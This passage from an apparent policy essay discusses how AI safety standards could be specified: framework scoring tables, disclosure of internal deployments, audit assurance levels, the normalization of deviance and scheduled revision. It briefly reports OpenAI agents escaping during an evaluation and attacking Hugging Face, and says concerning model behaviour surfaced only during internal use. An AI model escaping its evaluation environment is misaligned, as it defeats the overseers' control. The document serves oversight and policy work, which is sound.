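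If a developer outside a standards body causes a serious accident, the body's members will suffer for it however careful they have been. They may also lose customers to outsiders that spend less on testing. Neither problem arose within the US nuclear industry, because the regulator licensed every plant and every operator had joined INPO.

Access to a large market could bring in some outsiders. If American law eventually required models to pass the tests, a Chinese developer that wanted to sell in the United States would have to comply. Governments could also involve other countries in writing the standards, since Chinese officials have more reason to accept tests they helped write than tests from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three ways for government institutes to contribute, one of which would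 bring together the United States, China and other countries.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover. A developer can submit one for testing before release, but it cannot withdraw every copy if a later test finds a danger. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. The companies that signed the Paris call, including Mistral and Hugging Face, acknowledged this problem but did not say what they would do about it. Cloud companies could refuse to host models that had failed a common test, but people with enough computing power could still run them on their own machines.

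## What has to be specified first

A standards body cannot settle every part of a norm at once, so it has to choose where to begin. Developers' published safety frameworks give some idea of which parts companies can settle now and which nobody yet knows how to settle.

### What the frameworks settle

Stelling and colleagues grouped their 65 criteria into four areas with equal weight:

- risk identification: whether a company looks for known and unknown risks, and works out how each could lead to harm;
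- risk analysis: how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would show that a model is near the limit;
- risk treatment: what safeguards it uses, and how it checks that they work;
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits.

Two researchers initially scored each criterion on a seven-step scale, from 0% if a framework did not mention it to 100% if the framework fully met it. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two other researchers reviewed the scores for consistency.

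| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
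| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

An imaginary company that copied the best provision on every criterion (bottom row) would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow audits and board committees from banking or aviation, while good methods for setting limits on AI risk may not exist yet. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company, including OpenAI, said what probability of such harm it would accept.

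The scores have limits besides the gap between what companies write and what they do. A framework earned credit for describing a process even if the process was bad, so a company could score well for a clear threshold set far too high. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its promise to pause.

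### Specifying one norm in steps

One example is the demand that a developer test a model adequately before using it inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use unreleased models to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. The specific terms below are invented to show what each addition would let a critic prove.

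The first thing to specify is which models the norm covers. A developer may simultaneously be running early versions, research models and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an audit of the best-behaved model can therefore give a misleading picture of the whole company. The norm could cover every model above California's computing threshold, including versions the developer never plans to release. If a leak revealed that staff were using such an unreleased model untested, the developer could not reply that the norm applied only to products.

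The norm also needs an event that triggers the duty. "Before deployment" is too vague because people define deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the internal use of AI, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. The norm could instead require testing before anyone outside the team that trained the model can give it tasks to carry out on its own. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, introducing a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model more widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

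If the norm has a trigger, a critic who knows the dates can show that a developer tested too late. But this trigger would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they escaped. The norm should therefore also apply before any evaluation in which a model can use tools on a network.

The norm also has to specify what developers disclose, because critics would otherwise rarely know the dates. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose information about an internal model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and who governs it, to inform both public system cards and the private reports that laws such as SB 53 require. The norm could give a developer 30 days after the trigger to publish when it tested the model, which kinds of tests it ran, the main results and when staff began using the model. Details that might help an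 attacker could go to a regulator instead. The developer would also list its covered internal models every three months. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on the review before internal use, including the review's limitations, so a developer can evidently publish this kind of information.

A critic could then point to a missing report, or to a test dated after the first day of use, without waiting for a leak. The critic still could not verify that the list was complete or that the developer had run the tests as described.

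### Who checks the tests

Only someone with access to the company can find that out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they must take on trust.

| Level of assurance | Length and access | What it can find | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
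| 2. Moderate | Months; several systems, test logs, staff interviews | Careless testing; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
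| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already provide limited assurance and might manage moderate assurance by mid-year. They thought high assurance might be feasible in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year, if large investments began soon. They recommended limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

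Limited assurance would not be enough for this norm, because the auditors would examine one system and learn little about the developer's other models, including those it uses internally. With moderate assurance, they would rerun a sample of the developer's tests, read its decision records and check that the model they examined was the one in use. If they found that the developer had skipped or misreported a test, a critic could cite that finding. To find a model the developer had hidden, the auditors would probably need the third level, at which they can track how the developer uses its computing power.

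Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to audits, since a $1 million audit would add 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. Companies are more reluctant to give auditors the access they need. Apollo Research spent four months at OpenAI, about as long as a moderate-assurance audit takes, but covered a narrower subject.

The proposal also comes partly from people who would benefit from it, since its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess developers. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

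### What counts as failure and what follows

The norm can define some failures without specifying how much risk is acceptable. A developer would fail if it ran no tests before the trigger, if auditors could not reproduce its reported results, or if it refused them access without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as auditors in other fields do. A critic could then accuse the developer of a particular failure instead of having to persuade people that its testing was "inadequate".

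A developer that honestly reports weak tests is a harder case. Navaie argues that safety claims should have stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and irreversible. This principle gives the auditor a reason to require more testing for a model that might help make a biological weapon than for one that might write faulty code, but it doesn't establish how much testing is enough. The auditor would have to decide that and publish its reasons so that other developers would know what to expect.

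Finally, the norm has to specify what happens after a failure. It could require the developer to restrict the model to its testers until the auditor confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem, and allow the auditor to publish the finding within two weeks. If other staff kept using the model, critics could show that the developer had also ignored the consequence it had agreed to. The right to publish may be hard to secure. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since made partial promises on this.

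### Disclosure before thresholds

Developers do not have to agree on all these terms at once. Disclosure should come first, because critics and auditors cannot enforce any norm for a model they do not know exists. It also requires the least agreement, since developers could list their internal models every three months before settling when testing is due or how much is enough.

The trigger and the judge should be specified next, preferably together. Without a judge, the developer decides whether the trigger applies, as OpenAI did when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards. If the norm names a judge but no trigger, the judge may not review the model until staff have been using it for months.

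Numerical limits on risk can come last. Auditors can find missing and misreported tests without them, and even the best frameworks are weakest at risk analysis.

Experience in the chemical and nuclear industries mostly supports this order. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had detailed codes but no outside checks, and the codes did not make members cut pollution faster than other companies. In the nuclear industry, INPO began with broad criteria and inspectors and added detail later. But INPO also had a regulator behind it, so the order of specification was not the only difference.

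Some numbers can be set at the start. Google did this with its 90-day deadline for fixing software flaws, which anyone can check by counting days. By contrast, nobody knows how to measure whether a developer has exceeded a limit on the probability of a disaster. xAI's limit of 50% on a test of honesty falls in between. Critics could use it because the company had published its model's score, so even that limit required disclosure. The order should therefore postpone only limits on quantities that outsiders and auditors cannot yet measure reliably.

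One objection is that critics punish developers who disclose early. If two developers run equally weak tests and only one publishes them, critics will attack that one, and it may publish less next time. A norm that requires every developer to disclose the same minimum information on the same date can reduce this problem, but it cannot remove it while some developers refuse to take part.

Another objection is that this order leaves the most important question, how much danger is acceptable, until last. A developer could disclose everything on time, satisfy its auditors and still use a model that is too dangerous. This is a real drawback of starting with what critics can enforce soonest. But an early numerical limit would help only if someone could tell when a developer had crossed it.

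### The case against early precision

Even a requirement that auditors can easily check may be harmful if it comes too early. Anthropic's 24-hour review is precise, and another company could copy it immediately. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic acknowledged the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring the model's internal use. If the industry had made a 24-hour review its standard, every developer could have complied and still missed that behaviour. A safety team that wanted two weeks would also have had to explain to its managers why the standard was not enough.

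Companies may also do only what a precise rule requires. Calfee and Craswell's model implies that a developer moderately unsure of what critics want may add a safety margin, and that a precise rule removes its reason to do so. Brundage and colleagues raise a similar concern about narrow audits, which let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance. They want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods, so that the process does not lock in immature practices.

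Tests also go out of date. A developer can change a model's instructions, tools or filters without retraining it, so an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or be downgraded when one of them changes materially. But nobody has agreed yet on which changes are material.

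These are good reasons not to fix a list of tests or a number of hours too early, but weaker reasons to delay disclosure. Even if a developer published an uninformative report, critics could at least challenge it.

### How an unfixed standard drifts

Leaving a standard open has a different danger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. People in an organisation repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster, until they no longer see what they are doing as a violation. Vaughan based the idea on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. The night before the launch, engineers who feared that cold weather would make the seals fail had to prove that flying was unsafe, when NASA should have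 had to prove that it was safe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI developers. They compare *Challenger* with Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find four common causes:

- pressure to deliver, which makes safety work look like an obstacle;
- false confidence, because nothing has gone wrong so far;
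- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people who could act on them; and
- overseers who lose their independence, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the aviation regulator.

They argue that AI developers face all four. These companies also lack a mature standard to compare themselves with, so the industry's usual practice becomes the baseline. This is a particular problem for peer pressure, because a critic can shame a company for falling behind other developers but has no such comparison to make if they all become less careful together.

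A company that loosens a rule in its safety framework may be drifting, or it may have learned that the rule was a bad one. Some changes look like drift. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind replaced its example of dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and added a provision for comparing its risks with competitors'. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its promises. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or competitive events, which would indicate drift.

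Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is hard to place in either category. Kaplan pointed to competitors, which suggests drift, but Karnofsky pointed to a flaw in the promise itself, which the company could have discovered from experience. To tell the two categories apart, researchers would need to compare many revisions from several companies.

Barkett and colleagues concede they have not shown that drift is happening in AI. They chose three cases that ended in disaster, so the comparison cannot show how often organisations drift without a disaster. They also note that AI developers discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Still, their argument gives a good reason to settle early who has the burden of proof. If the evidence about a model is missing or unclear, the norm should keep the model with the testers until someone produces better evidence.

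### Fixed rules and scheduled revision

A norm needs to change as models improve, but not whenever a developer finds it inconvenient. One option is a dated rule, such as a requirement to run every test on a list published on 1 January 2027. Developers cannot quietly weaken the list, and critics know what is on it. But if half of the tests stopped being informative each year, only a quarter would still be useful after two years.

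The other option is to revise the list on a schedule. If the judge replaced outdated tests every six months, about 71% of the list would still be informative just before each revision. Critics would have to learn a new list twice a year, and companies could lobby for easier tests at each revision. The judge could limit this lobbying by publishing the reasons for each change and by refusing to relax a test just because a rival had released a model. The old list should stay in force until the new one is ready, so nobody gains by delaying the revision.

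A norm can combine fixed and revisable parts. The duty to disclose, the trigger and the auditor's right to publish can stay fixed for years because they do not depend much on which tests are currently useful. The list of tests needs regular revision and an extra review after a serious incident. Google similarly kept its 90-day deadline but adjusted the details.

Six months may still be too long if a new model passes every test on the list. Those results would no longer help show whether the model was safe, so the developer should have to let only its testers use the model until the auditor found a better way to assess it.
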